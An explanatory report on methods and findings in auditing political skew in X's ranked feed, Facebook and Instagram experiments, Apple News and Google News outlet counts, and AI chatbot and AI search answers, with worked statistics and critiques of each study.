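Ye, Luceri and Ferrara tested X with simulated accounts during the 2024 presidential election. According to Duskin and colleagues' summary, whom an account followed again had a large effect on its feed, and accounts that followed nobody saw a right-leaning skew. The partisan test accounts in 2024 followed only media and political accounts, while the 2022 accounts could follow anyone, so the sizes of the effects are not comparable. Accounts that follow nobody are useful for finding out what X shows by default, but they don't reliably indicate what established users see, because those users' feeds depend heavily on whom they follow.

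## Comparing a ranked feed with an unranked one

Because a feed depends so much on whom its user follows, researchers measure the effect of ranking by comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one.

### What the comparison isolates

People who choose a chronological feed differ from people who keep the ranked one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that on X in 2023 they were older, better educated and more frequent users. Comparing the two groups directly would therefore mix the effects of ranking with those of age and education. Assigning feeds at random avoids this because the groups should then be alike on average in every other way, including traits nobody measured. Any later difference too large to be chance then comes from the feed.

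An auditor can also record both feeds for the same user at the same moment. This takes fewer people, but it can't measure effects on opinions, because nobody gets only one of the feeds.

Neither method isolates the order of posts alone, since X's ranked feed also includes posts from strangers.

The chronological feed also reflects past recommendations. Suppose the ranked feed shows a user a conservative commentator, and the user follows him. His posts now appear in the chronological feed too, so researchers comparing the two feeds would no longer attribute them to ranking. The study's design determines how much of this effect researchers miss.

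| Design | What the measured difference includes |
|---|---|
| Record both feeds for the same user | What ranking adds and removes, given the accounts the user follows now |
| Move users from ranked to chronological | The loss of ranking, though users keep the accounts they found through it |
| Move users from chronological to ranked | Ranking, plus accounts users find through it during the study |
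| Keep one group on a chronological feed for years | Ranking, plus accounts the other group found through it over those years |

A chronological feed isn't neutral in other ways either. It gives the most space to accounts that post most often, such as news outlets.

### The amplification ratio

When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it left a random 1% of its users on the chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) compared this control group, which had nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a sample of 4% of the other users, who had the ranked feed. Five of the six researchers had worked for Twitter, and the sixth was its paid consultant.

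Their measure counts how many people a set of tweets reaches. A tweet reaches someone if at least half of it stays on the screen for half a second.

amplification ratio = (share of ranked group reached / share of chronological group reached) − 1

Suppose a country has 40,000 users in the ranked group and 10,000 in the chronological group. A party's tweets reach 12,000 users in the ranked group (30%) and 2,000 in the chronological group (20%). The ratio is 0.30/0.20 − 1, or 50%, so a user with the ranked feed is 50% more likely to see the party's tweets. A ratio of 0% means ranking makes no difference to reach, and 100% means it doubles reach.

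These percentages measure increases in reach, so dividing one party's percentage by another's overstates the difference between them. In Canada, the ratio was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives, which means ranking multiplied the Liberals' reach by 1.43 and the Conservatives' by 2.67. The Conservatives' relative gain was therefore 2.67/1.43, or 1.87, whereas dividing 167 by 43 would give almost 4. In the United Kingdom, Labour's 112% and the Conservatives' 176% give a relative gain of 1.30.

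### Legislators and news on Twitter

Huszár's group studied tweets from 3,634 accounts belonging to national legislators in seven countries between April 1 and August 15, 2020. They compared the largest mainstream left-wing and right-wing parties in each country. Ranking amplified the right-wing party significantly more in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Japan. The difference in Germany was not significant.

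The ranking usually amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate parties in the same country. It favoured the Conservatives both in Britain, where they were in power, and in Canada, where they were in opposition, so it did not consistently favour governing parties.

The pattern disappeared when the researchers calculated a ratio for each politician. Some politicians had ratios of up to 400% and others lost reach, but the ratios were not significantly linked to party. Both results can be true because politicians in the same party may share an audience.

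Suppose each group has 100 users and each party has two politicians. On the chronological feed, both of a party's politicians reach the same 10 users. Ranking doubles each politician's reach to 20 users, so all four have a ratio of 100%. The two left-wing politicians still share one audience, so their party reaches 20 users and its ratio is also 100%. The two right-wing politicians now reach separate audiences, so their party reaches 40 users and its ratio is 300%.

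The study found that ranking spread right-wing parties' messages to more people, but it did not find that a typical right-wing politician got a bigger boost than a typical left-wing one. The ratios for individual politicians varied so much, however, that the test could have missed a modest difference.

In Huszár and colleagues' analysis of US news, the size of the right's lead in amplification depended on whose outlet ratings they used. They analyzed about 100 million tweets linking to outlets rated by AllSides and 89 million linking to outlets rated by Ad Fontes Media. With the AllSides ratings, ranking amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and the partisan right marginally more than the partisan left. With the Ad Fontes ratings, the partisan left stood out for its low amplification, at 10.5%. The two companies mostly agree about right-leaning outlets, but Ad Fontes tends to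 place left-leaning ones closer to neutral.

Huszár and colleagues think their ratios probably understate the effect of ranking. People on the chronological feed still saw tweets that others had found through ranking and then retweeted, which made the two groups more alike. Some users in the ranked group had also switched ranking off. Twitter kept changing the ranking, partly in response to this experiment, so the results describe the feed as it was in 2020.

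### Switching ranking on and off at X

Gauthier and colleagues measured opinions as well as exposure. They worked independently of X, relying on its users' ability to choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. In July 2023, the polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, surveyed them and randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds. Participants earned the equivalent of $2.50 for keeping to the assigned feed and completing a second survey about seven weeks later.

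The 4,965 people who finished were 46% Democrats, 32% independents and 21% Republicans. Since most had been using the ranked feed, which was the default, the study amounted to two experiments:

- **Switching ranking on.** Of the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, 580 moved to the ranked feed and 626 stayed.
- **Switching ranking off.** Of the 3,759 who had been using the ranked feed, 1,841 moved to the chronological feed and 1,918 stayed.

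About 85% said they had kept to the assigned feed always or most of the time. The researchers compared everyone by the feed they were assigned, whether or not they had kept to it. This preserves the benefit of randomisation but slightly understates the effect on people who did comply.

| Difference from those who stayed, in percentage points | Ranking on | Ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
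| Considered the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second is. The researchers also combined all the policy and current-events questions into one index to avoid relying on any single question. Switching ranking on moved this index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move someone from the middle to about the 55th percentile. This is a small change for one person, though it came from using one app with a different setting for seven weeks.

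Switching ranking off moved the index by only 0.02 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. This experiment had three times as many people as the other, so it would very probably have detected an effect of 0.12 in the opposite direction.

Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel about their own party than about the other. The ranked feed does seem to have influenced views on matters in the news. This shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed, but the researchers warn that the sample was too small to compare such groups reliably.

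### What the ranked feed contained

Some participants (784 at the start of the study and 599 at the end) also ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Llama 3, a language model, labelled the posts by political side and type of account.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% | +19.9% |
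| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% | +3.1% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% | +27.4% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% | −58.1% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% | +21.5% |

The last column comes from a model that compares each user's two feeds, so it differs slightly from what the raw shares would give.

Ranking reduced news from both sides by more than half. Posts from liberal outlets fell from 8.5% of the feed to 3.7%, and posts from conservative outlets fell from 3.2% to 1.3%. Liberal outlets lost more posts because they had made up more of the chronological feed. Ranking can therefore move a feed to the right even when it cuts both sides by about the same proportion.

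Whether the ranked feed leaned left or right depends on the baseline. Of the posts that took a side, 66% were liberal in the ranked feed and 69% were liberal in the chronological feed. The ranked feed therefore leaned left by 16 percentage points compared with an even split, but right by about three points compared with the chronological feed. A conservative who complains that X shows mostly liberal posts and a liberal who complains that its algorithm promotes conservative ones could both cite this study.

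The result of comparing the feed with equal shares also depends heavily on who took part. Among Democrats, conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political posts in the chronological feed and 9.3% in the ranked one. Among Republicans and independents, they made up 52.4% and 54.2%, so an audit of only this group would have found that X leaned right against equal shares. Ranking moved the feed to the right in both groups, by 3.9 points for Democrats and 1.8 for the others. A comparison with the chronological feed therefore finds a shift to the right whatever the sample's mix of parties, but the size of the shift depends on that mix.

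### The role of newly followed accounts

Ranking appeared to move opinions to the right, but removing it did not move them back. Gauthier and colleagues looked for an explanation in whom people followed, using the accounts of 2,387 participants who had shared their usernames.

People who moved to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of conservative activists, but not liberal accounts or news outlets. People who left the ranked feed did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed, so they may still have been following accounts that the ranking had led them to.

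The researchers then examined the chronological feeds that participants had, or would have had, at the end of the study. Among people who started on the chronological feed, the share of conservative posts in their chronological feeds was nine percentage points higher for those who then spent seven weeks on the ranked feed than for those who stayed. There was no such difference before the experiment.

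That is about three times the 2.9-point gap between the same user's ranked and chronological feeds. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 to 15.5 points, because few of the people with the extension had started on the chronological feed. If it is even roughly right, an audit that only records the two feeds side by side can miss a large part of ranking's effect, because ranking also influences which new accounts users follow, and those accounts' posts then appear in the chronological feed used as the baseline.

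Newly followed accounts may not be the whole explanation. Switching ranking on raised the share of people following conservative accounts by only 3.7 percentage points, so most people did not change whether they followed such accounts. Participants had also chosen their original feed themselves, so random assignment establishes the effect of each switch but not why the two effects differ. The results held when the researchers reweighted the two groups to match on age, education and similar traits, but someone who deliberately avoids a ranked feed may still react to it differently from someone who never changed the default.

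### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

An earlier and much larger experiment had found no political effect. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment, which the researchers ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. It included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton's public affairs school (Princeton SPIA, 2023). From October to December 2020, the researchers gave a random sample of these users a chronological feed and left the rest on the ranked one.

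*First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from CSMaP, a New York University research centre, reports that the group with the ranked feed spent 73% more time per day than the average US user, and the group with the chronological feed 37% more. The chronological group therefore spent about a fifth less time than the ranked group (1.37/1.73 = 0.79).

On both platforms, people with the chronological feed saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarisation, issue polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

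This result is consistent with the one from X. Guess's team only switched ranking off, and switching it off on X did not change opinions either. It is still unknown whether moving Facebook users from a chronological feed to a ranked one would change their opinions. The X result is a weak guide, because ranking increased political content on X but reduced it on Facebook and Instagram.

Meta's involvement made the large sample possible but left the researchers dependent on the company. In a letter to *Science*, which published the study, Bagchi and colleagues objected that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking around the 2020 election to limit misinformation. If so, the study compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the ranked one.

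*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a 10-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 campaign. The researchers used software to move posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in the feed, and this changed how participants felt about the other party. The experiment tested one deliberate change to the feed, whereas Gauthier's tested X's own ranking, which changes many things at once.

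### Paired feeds from February 2023

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), 806 Americans let researchers record their ranked and chronological Twitter feeds at the same time in February 2023. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these feeds by account, which makes it possible to see who gains from ranking.

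About 77% of the participants leaned left, so Efstratiou's group matched each of the 188 right-leaning participants with a similar left-leaning one. They classed an account as left- or right-leaning by which of these 376 people followed it, then counted how many of the 376 saw it in each feed.

Ranking increased the reach of right-leaning accounts and reduced that of left-leaning ones. Elon Musk's own account gained the most, appearing in the chronological feeds of 94 participants and the ranked feeds of 179. Those that lost the most included The Onion, a satirical site, and news organisations such as the Associated Press and The New York Times. In the full sample, right-leaning accounts appeared in Democrats' ranked feeds about twice as often as the accounts those Democrats followed would predict, and in Republicans' ranked feeds 13% more often than predicted. Gauthier's group found similar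 patterns that summer, when ranking also reduced the reach of news and increased that of conservative posts more among Democrats.

Efstratiou and colleagues then used a statistical model of 2,667 accounts to test whether politics still mattered after controlling for other differences, including whether Musk had replied to or retweeted the account, what kind of verification it had and how often its posts stirred up conflict. With these held constant, right-leaning accounts no longer had an advantage over neutral ones. The researchers conclude that right-leaning accounts may have ranked higher because of their behaviour and Musk's attention rather than their politics.

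That conclusion needs qualifying. Left-leaning accounts still lost exposure relative to neutral ones in the same model, so some of the gap between left and right probably remained. Musk had also replied to or retweeted 17% of the right-leaning accounts but only 4% of the left-leaning ones. If his attention increased an account's reach, his political preferences could influence the feed that way, and holding his attention constant removes that influence from the result. Musk's attention and the other traits were not assigned at random, so the model cannot establish what caused the gains.

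### X's feed since 2023

Gauthier's experiment ended almost a year before Musk endorsed Trump in July 2024. In later measurements, ranking still moved the feed to the right. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 simulated accounts on X from November 5 to 28, 2024. Right-leaning posts took up a 23.3% larger share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. Left-leaning posts took up a 6.1% smaller share, but that difference was not statistically significant.

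Morosini and colleagues call these figures amplification ratios too, but their ratios compare shares of posts, while Huszár's compares shares of people reached. A party could reach twice as many people without taking up twice as much of anyone's feed. The 23.3% is therefore more comparable to Gauthier's 19.9% than to the 167% for Canada's Conservatives. It was also measured on newly created accounts in the weeks after a presidential election, so it is not good evidence that the skew had grown since 2023.

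In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recorded the ranked and unranked feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024. (The lead author is Ziv Epstein, not the Google critic Robert Epstein.) Participants completed a questionnaire about values such as tolerance and humility, and posts that clashed with their answers were more likely to appear in the ranked feed. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026) reports that the effect was stronger for Democrats. The study doesn't measure partisan skew directly, because posts that clash with a user's values don't necessarily come from the other party.

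Some conservatives claim the reverse. *Can't Blame Jack Dorsey This Time* (Schneider, 2025), published on the conservative media-criticism site NewsBusters, says that X was still boosting Democratic members of Congress at the expense of Republicans. Studies of all political posts can't rule this out, because a feed could favour conservative posts overall but still favour Democratic legislators. But to show that ranking boosts a politician, an auditor needs to know how many people would have seen the same posts without it. View counts alone aren't enough, because they also depend on how many followers the politician has and how often they post.

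Comparing a ranked feed with an unranked one has become slightly harder on X. In November 2025, X began using its AI system, Grok, to rank the "Following" feed, which had been chronological, Social Media Today reported. Users can still choose an unranked version, Musk said in a post quoted in NDTV's *Elon Musk Launches 'Following' Feed On X*. An auditor who compares the "For You" and "Following" tabs without switching to the unranked version is now comparing two ranked feeds, and will probably underestimate the effect of ranking.

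The ranked feed has changed as well. In July 2026, X fixed a fault that may have put too many posts from strangers into users' main feeds, according to MediaPost's *X* (2026). All the measurements of X described here predate both changes, so they can't show how far its current feed leans.

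## Counting outlets in news apps

A news app shows its most prominent stories to nearly everyone in a country, whereas each user of a social feed sees something different. One person with a phone can therefore audit those stories without simulated accounts, by writing down which outlets appear and looking up how each one leans. Most of the published accusations against Apple News and Google News rest on such counts.

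### Editors and software

Apple's help page *News* describes the app as "curated by editors and personalized for you". Apple says it personalises the Today feed based on the channels and topics a person follows and on what they read, save or share. Editors choose the Top Stories, and a user's settings have little effect on them. According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 14, stories from blocked channels could still appear among the editors' picks as placeholders, which the user could tap to open.

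In *Auditing News Curation Systems*, Bandy and Diakopoulos (2019) recorded Apple News for 62 days in 2019 to compare its Top Stories, which editors chose, with its Trending Stories, which an algorithm chose. The editors drew on a wider range of sources and spread their choices more evenly among them. They also picked more news about policy and international events, while the algorithm picked more about celebrities and entertainment. The audit was mainly about diversity of sources and subjects, not political lean.

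Apple may have since changed how it fills Trending Stories. AllSides' *Apple News Continues to Show Left-Wing Bias* (2026) describes it as another section that editors pick by hand, and cites Apple for this. Before blaming editors or software for a skew, an auditor should check which of them currently picks the section's stories.

Google News uses software to choose and order stories. It shows the same headline topics to everyone who shares a language and region, but personalises other sections, such as "For you". Google says the software identifies top stories mainly by what publishers are writing about, then selects articles on each story by factors such as prominence, freshness and the source's authoritativeness. Even if the software ignores politics, as Google says, its results could still be skewed, because the first step reflects what most publishers cover and the second favours established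 newsrooms.

### The January 2026 count

The Media Research Center (MRC) is a conservative non-profit that campaigns against what it sees as liberal bias in the media and censorship by technology companies. Its president, David Bozell, said the group turned to news apps after noticing how much traffic they attracted (Tani, 2026, *Apple News’ political honeymoon is over as MAGA ratchets up the pressure*). It began publishing counts in November 2025.

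The group also has a stake in the outcome. It applied to have NewsBusters and another of its publications included in Apple News, and Apple replied that it was "no longer accepting unsolicited applications", according to NewsBusters' *‘Deceptive Trade’?* (2026).

Fox Business' *Apple News boosts left-leaning news outlets, shuts out conservative sources*, a republished New York Post story, describes the January count. Researchers recorded the top 20 Apple News stories every morning for 31 days, 620 in total, at about 10:00 Eastern time until January 12 and at 8:30 after that. They used AllSides' ratings to assign 440 stories to left-leaning outlets, 180 to centre outlets and none to right-leaning ones. The Washington Post had 72 stories, the Associated Press and The Wall Street Journal 54 each, NBC News 50, The Guardian 34 and NPR 25. The New York Post and Fox News had none.

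A White House page on media bias soon misstated the result, crediting the MRC with finding that Apple News promoted 620 stories from left-leaning organisations. That total includes 180 stories from centre outlets. The MRC had encouraged the mistake with a graphic that compared 620 stories from "left-leaning and other outlets" with zero from the right.

### What a count of zero can show

Suppose a share s of the stories that editors could have chosen came from right-leaning outlets, and the editors made n independent choices at random. The probability of choosing none from the right is

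P(none) = (1 − s)ⁿ

With s at 5% and n at 620, this probability is 0.95⁶²⁰, or about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. But editors' choices are not independent, because a story can stay at the top for two days and an editor who trusts an outlet will return to it. The table shows how the probability for January changes if the 620 stories reflect fewer than 620 independent choices.

| Right-leaning share of eligible stories | 620 choices | 155 choices (five a day) | 31 choices (one a day) |
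|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 65 trillion | 1 in 2,800 | 1 in 5 |
| 1% | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5 | 3 in 4 |

January was part of a longer run in which the MRC found no right-leaning outlet on 99 consecutive mornings, from November 6 to February 12. Even if only 1% of eligible stories came from right-leaning outlets, five independent choices a day would produce such a run less than 1% of the time, so chance is not a reasonable explanation.

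Ruling out chance leaves several other explanations, and the count cannot show which are correct. Apple's editors may avoid conservative viewpoints. They may apply a quality standard that few right-leaning outlets meet. Some outlets may have no agreement to publish in the app. The ratings may also classify ordinary news reports as leaning to one side.

Licensing can explain only part of the gap. AppleInsider, a news site about Apple products, points out that Breitbart does not publish on Apple News, so the editors could not have picked it. But Fox News, the New York Post and the Washington Examiner do publish there. Apple's control over who can join is also a form of curation, so an audit should count the outlets Apple rejected as well as those it admitted.

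The quality explanation is harder to assess. Moon (2026), in *Apple & Google News Feature Outlets Favored by Ad Fontes, NewsGuard Ratings*, reports for the MRC that both apps feature outlets that two rating companies score highly, and regards this as more evidence of imbalance. The same pattern would appear if Apple and Google preferred reliable sources, or if they shared the rating companies' political preferences. Reliability ratings from politically balanced panels would help distinguish these possibilities.

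The effect of the ratings is easy to test because the ratings of two large outlets are disputed. AllSides rates the Associated Press as left but Reuters, a similar wire service, as centre, so an editor who replaces an AP report with a Reuters one changes the count. The Wall Street Journal's news pages count as centre, although its opinion pages lean right.

| Treatment of the two outlets | Left | Centre | Right |
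|---|---|---|---|
| As the MRC counted them | 440 | 180 | 0 |
| Associated Press moved to the centre | 386 | 234 | 0 |
| All Wall Street Journal stories moved to the right | 440 | 126 | 54 |
| Both changes | 386 | 180 | 54 |

Moving the Journal is an extreme assumption, since many of its 54 stories were probably straight news. Even with both changes, left-leaning outlets outnumber right-leaning ones by seven to one, so the skew towards the left remains large. But the figure of zero depends on how the auditor classifies one newspaper.

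The 620 stories also included 30 from The Athletic, a sports site owned by The New York Times, and 27 items made by Apple, mostly links to its daily podcast. A football report should not count as political content, but excluding these items hardly changes the result. If the MRC counted all 57 as left-leaning, removing them would lower the left's share from 71% to 68%.

### The critics and the group's replies

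AppleInsider and Android Authority object that the MRC looked only at the top 20 stories at set times in the morning. AppleInsider found a Fox News story in the featured section, posted at about 5 p.m., and says that right-leaning outlets also appeared in Top Stories during the study period. It gives no count of them, and the Fox News example dates from after the MRC's report became news. Dan Schneider, an MRC vice-president, replied that the group had tried different times and settled on mornings for consistency. Neither side has published a count for the whole day. Recording the page every hour on a few randomly chosen days would settle the question. If conservative outlets appeared mainly in the evening, the morning selection would still be skewed, and many people read the news then.

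Gilman (2026), in *Speech, Section 5, and Some Curious Scribbling*, checked the app himself on March 22 and 23. He saw Fox News among the top stories on the first day, along with Reuters, Bloomberg and the Los Angeles Times, and found no clear pattern. This is consistent with the MRC's full-year count, which works out at one right-leaning story every four or five days, so anyone who checks for two days has a fair chance of seeing one.

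Tani also objects that the app's content varies with the outlets each user follows. The MRC answered that the editors' picks override a user's preferences. When its researchers tried to block The Wall Street Journal, they saw a warning that the Journal's stories would disappear "except when selected by the Apple News editors", as The Washington Times (2026) reported. The MRC is right about Top Stories, and Apple's own guide supports it. The objection does apply to the rest of the app, where a reader who follows National Review or The Daily Wire may see plenty of conservative journalism. According to Apple, users can also limit the Today feed to channels they follow.

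The most serious objection is that the MRC has no baseline. AppleInsider says that centre and left-of-centre outlets use the platform more than right-leaning ones do, and Gilman doubts that anyone can say what neutrality would mean here. Bozell replied that there are "plenty of center-right news outlets for Apple to choose from", but even if so, the number of outlets doesn't show how many stories they published that morning on the events the editors wanted to cover. Apple said its app carries more than 3,000 publications, including Fox News and the New York Post, but a publication can be in the app without Apple's editors promoting it.

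Older data give a rough idea of the supply of news. In the GDELT news database, 69% of the articles from rated outlets in late 2017 came from left-leaning ones. Among the Apple News stories that the MRC assigned to either side over a full year, 98% came from left-leaning outlets. The gap suggests that supply alone is unlikely to explain the editors' choices, but it does not measure bias, because the two figures use different rating scales and GDELT covers many outlets that Apple does not carry.

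### The later counts

On February 11, 2026, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission wrote to Apple about the reports. Two days later, a right-leaning outlet appeared in the morning top 20 for the first time since November. NewsBusters' *Apple News After Viral MRC Study, Ups Right-Leaning Outlets Inclusion* (2026) reports 400 left-leaning and eight right-leaning stories out of 530 from rated outlets in February. Seven of the eight came from Fox News, which confirms its stories were available to the editors. The timing suggests Apple responded to the pressure, though the company has not said so.

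Those eight stories also show the limits of counting outlets. Their subjects included colon cancer, a delayed NASA launch and the arrest of the former Prince Andrew. Each counts as right-leaning, although few readers would see a conservative viewpoint in a report on a delayed launch. Apple could improve its score by publishing more such stories from Fox News without showing readers any more conservative opinion.

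*60 to 1* (Moon, 2026) reports these totals for the two apps in the first full year of counting. The centre figures are what remains after subtracting the left and right figures from each total.

| Stories from rated outlets | Apple News | Google News |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 4,832 (71%) | 4,283 (68%) |
| Centre | 1,936 (28%) | 1,795 (28%) |
| Right-leaning | 81 (1%) | 239 (4%) |
| Left per right | 60 | 18 |

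The apps' shares are close, even though their ratios of 60 and 18 are far apart. When the right's share is near zero, a few dozen stories can double or halve the ratio, so an audit should report shares as well.

Bozell blames Apple's slant on its editor-in-chief, Lauren Kern, a former deputy editor at The New York Times Magazine. That argument is weakened by Google's figures, because software that supposedly ignores politics produced nearly the same left-leaning share. Much of the skew probably comes from something both apps have in common, such as the supply of news, a preference for large newsrooms or the ratings themselves. The editors could still be responsible for the difference between 4% and 1%.

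The MRC also tracked MSN and Yahoo News. Moon (2026), in *Election Interference?*, counted 1,153 right-leaning stories among 21,096 from rated outlets on all four apps between November 1, 2025, and September 6, 2026. Apple and Google together carried only 320 all year, so at least 833 of the 1,153 came from MSN and Yahoo. The same ratings give quite different results for different apps, so the rating scale cannot be the only reason Apple's figure is so low.

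### AllSides' own audits

AllSides has done its own counts of outlets on news apps. It put the left's share of Google News at 65% in a 2018 report, and some of its later audits can be compared with the MRC's.

| Audit | App | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllSides, 2022 | Google News | 61% | 3% |
| AllSides, 2023 | Google News | 63% | 6% |
| MRC, first full year | Google News | 68% | 4% |
| AllSides, 2023 | Apple News | 53% | 1% |
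| AllSides, October 2025 | Apple News | 50% | 2% |
| MRC, first full year | Apple News | 71% | 1% |

Both groups agree that right-leaning outlets get very little space, but both used AllSides' ratings, so this is weaker confirmation than it seems. An audit with a different scale, such as one based on who shares each outlet's stories, would be a better check.

AllSides and the MRC report different shares for Apple News partly because AllSides includes outlets it has not rated, while the MRC counts only rated outlets. AllSides recorded the app at 10:00 each morning from October 6 to 19, 2025, and one of the five most frequent sources, BuzzFeed, was unrated. In Trending Stories, AllSides found 46% from the left, 12% from the centre and 5% from the right, which leaves 37% unrated. Dropping the unrated stories would raise the left's share to 73% and the right's to 8%.

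In the Top Stories section, AllSides found 54% from the left and none from the right. That supports the MRC's finding for mornings but doesn't resolve the complaint about evenings. AllSides says it did not investigate whether the skew was intentional. It also has an interest in the result, because it runs a news feed that it promotes as a balanced alternative to these apps.

AllSides found that one aggregator, RealClearPolitics, took 32% of its articles from the left and 35% from the right. Editors can evidently fill a page with nearly equal shares if they try. Whether Apple or Google should do the same depends on the choice of baseline.

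### Questions for any outlet count

These questions apply equally to a conservative group's count of Apple News and a progressive group's count of a site that favours Fox News.

- Who counted the stories, who rated the outlets, and does either stand to gain from the result?
- Which section did they record, at what times and with what settings, and have they published the screenshots?
- How many stories from each side could the app have chosen?
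- What did they do with unrated outlets, sport and the app's own material?
- Does the headline figure add centre outlets to one side?
- How much does the result change if one or two large outlets move to another category?
- Does the same method give a different result for a rival app, or with someone else's ratings?

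## Auditing answers written by AI models

A chatbot gives the user one written answer, and search engines now often put a similar answer above their links. Such an answer has no ranked results to weight by position, and it may not name any outlets. The auditor has to examine what the answer includes and omits, and whether the system answers at all.

### What to measure in a written answer

| Feature | Measure |
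|---|---|
| Cited sources | Average lean of the linked outlets, and the share of answers with no links |
| Parties and issues | Each side's share of the mentions |
| Framing | Space, arguments and loaded terms for each side |
| Refusals | Refusal rate for right-wing requests minus the rate for left-wing ones |
| Support | Share of claims that the cited pages back up |

Framing is the hardest of these to score. A simple measure compares the space each side gets:

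balance = (words for the right − words for the left) / words for both

An answer about a tax proposal might give three arguments for each side but spend 150 words on the left's and 50 on the right's. It would be balanced by a count of arguments but score −0.5 on this measure. Neither method detects whether an answer presents one side's claims as fact and attributes the other's to "critics", so someone also has to read a sample of the answers.

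Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) checked whether the pages cited in Google's AI summaries support the summaries' claims. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, they ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and split the summaries into 98,020 separate claims. About 4% of the claims conflicted with the pages cited, and another 7% did not appear in the text the researchers could retrieve. A political audit would compare these rates for claims that help each side.

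A search engine's closest equivalent to refusing a question is showing no AI summary. Xu and colleagues got summaries for 65% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest, and markedly fewer on politically sensitive topics. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch ran 4,480 election searches on Google before three German state elections in September 2026. Summaries appeared for some queries but not for similar ones, according to the news briefing site Renascence. Reuter (2026) described Google's approach as opaque and hard to follow in *Informationsroulette bei den Landtagswahlen*. Spielkamp and Helming (2026) wrote for AlgorithmWatch, in *KI und Demokratie*, that some summaries amounted to a kind of voting recommendation. Such inconsistency is a fault, but it is political bias only if summaries appear more often for some parties than for others, or are more favourable to them.

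### How many times to ask

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal once and an essay the next time. Suppose a model refuses 10% of requests to defend a left-wing policy and 20% of requests to defend a right-wing one. An auditor who makes one request for each side will see no difference in refusals 74% of the time and a refusal only for the left-wing policy 8% of the time.

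For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

answers for each side, where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates.

| Refusal rates | Answers needed for each side |
|---|---|
| 10% and 40% | 29 |
| 10% and 20% | 197 |
| 10% and 15% | 683 |

The 205 chatbot answers that Damião and colleagues collected before the 2024 elections could therefore reveal only large differences.

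Repeating one prompt 197 times shows only how the model responds to that wording. When an auditor wants to generalize about the model, answers to the same prompt have to be treated as clustered, like videos from one TikTok account. If an auditor asks 10 prompts 20 times each and the correlation between answers to the same prompt is 0.5, the 200 answers provide about as much information as 19 independent ones. It is much better to ask about 200 different prompts once each, with a few repeats to measure the randomness. The auditor should also record the date and model version, because companies update their models often.

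### The outlets that AI search cites

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) used questions that real people asked on AI Search Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI search models and pick the better one. Between March and May 2025, 12 models from three companies produced 366,087 citations there, 9% of them to news outlets. Yang scored each outlet by which party's voters shared it on Twitter, and counted scores below −0.33 as left and above +0.33 as right.

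| Share of news citations | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% |
| Google | 26.3% | 72.8% | 0.8% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 75.2% | 1.2% |

The paper's text swaps the centre figures for Google and Perplexity, but only the arrangement above adds up to 100%.

Right-leaning outlets are almost absent from the news citations. The left-leaning share depends heavily on the cut-offs, which put an outlet on the left only if Democrats were about twice as likely as Republicans to post links to it. The New York Times, CNN and the Associated Press all count as centre. The Associated Press supplied 12.2% of the OpenAI models' news citations, and counting it as left-leaning, as AllSides does, would raise their left-leaning share from 14.5% to 26.7%.

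The scores are also wrong in the other direction. El País, Le Monde and the Russian outlet RBC account for more than a quarter of the OpenAI models' left-leaning citations. They are rated as left-leaning based on which Americans share them, a poor measure of a foreign outlet's politics. Most of the users' questions also weren't about politics.

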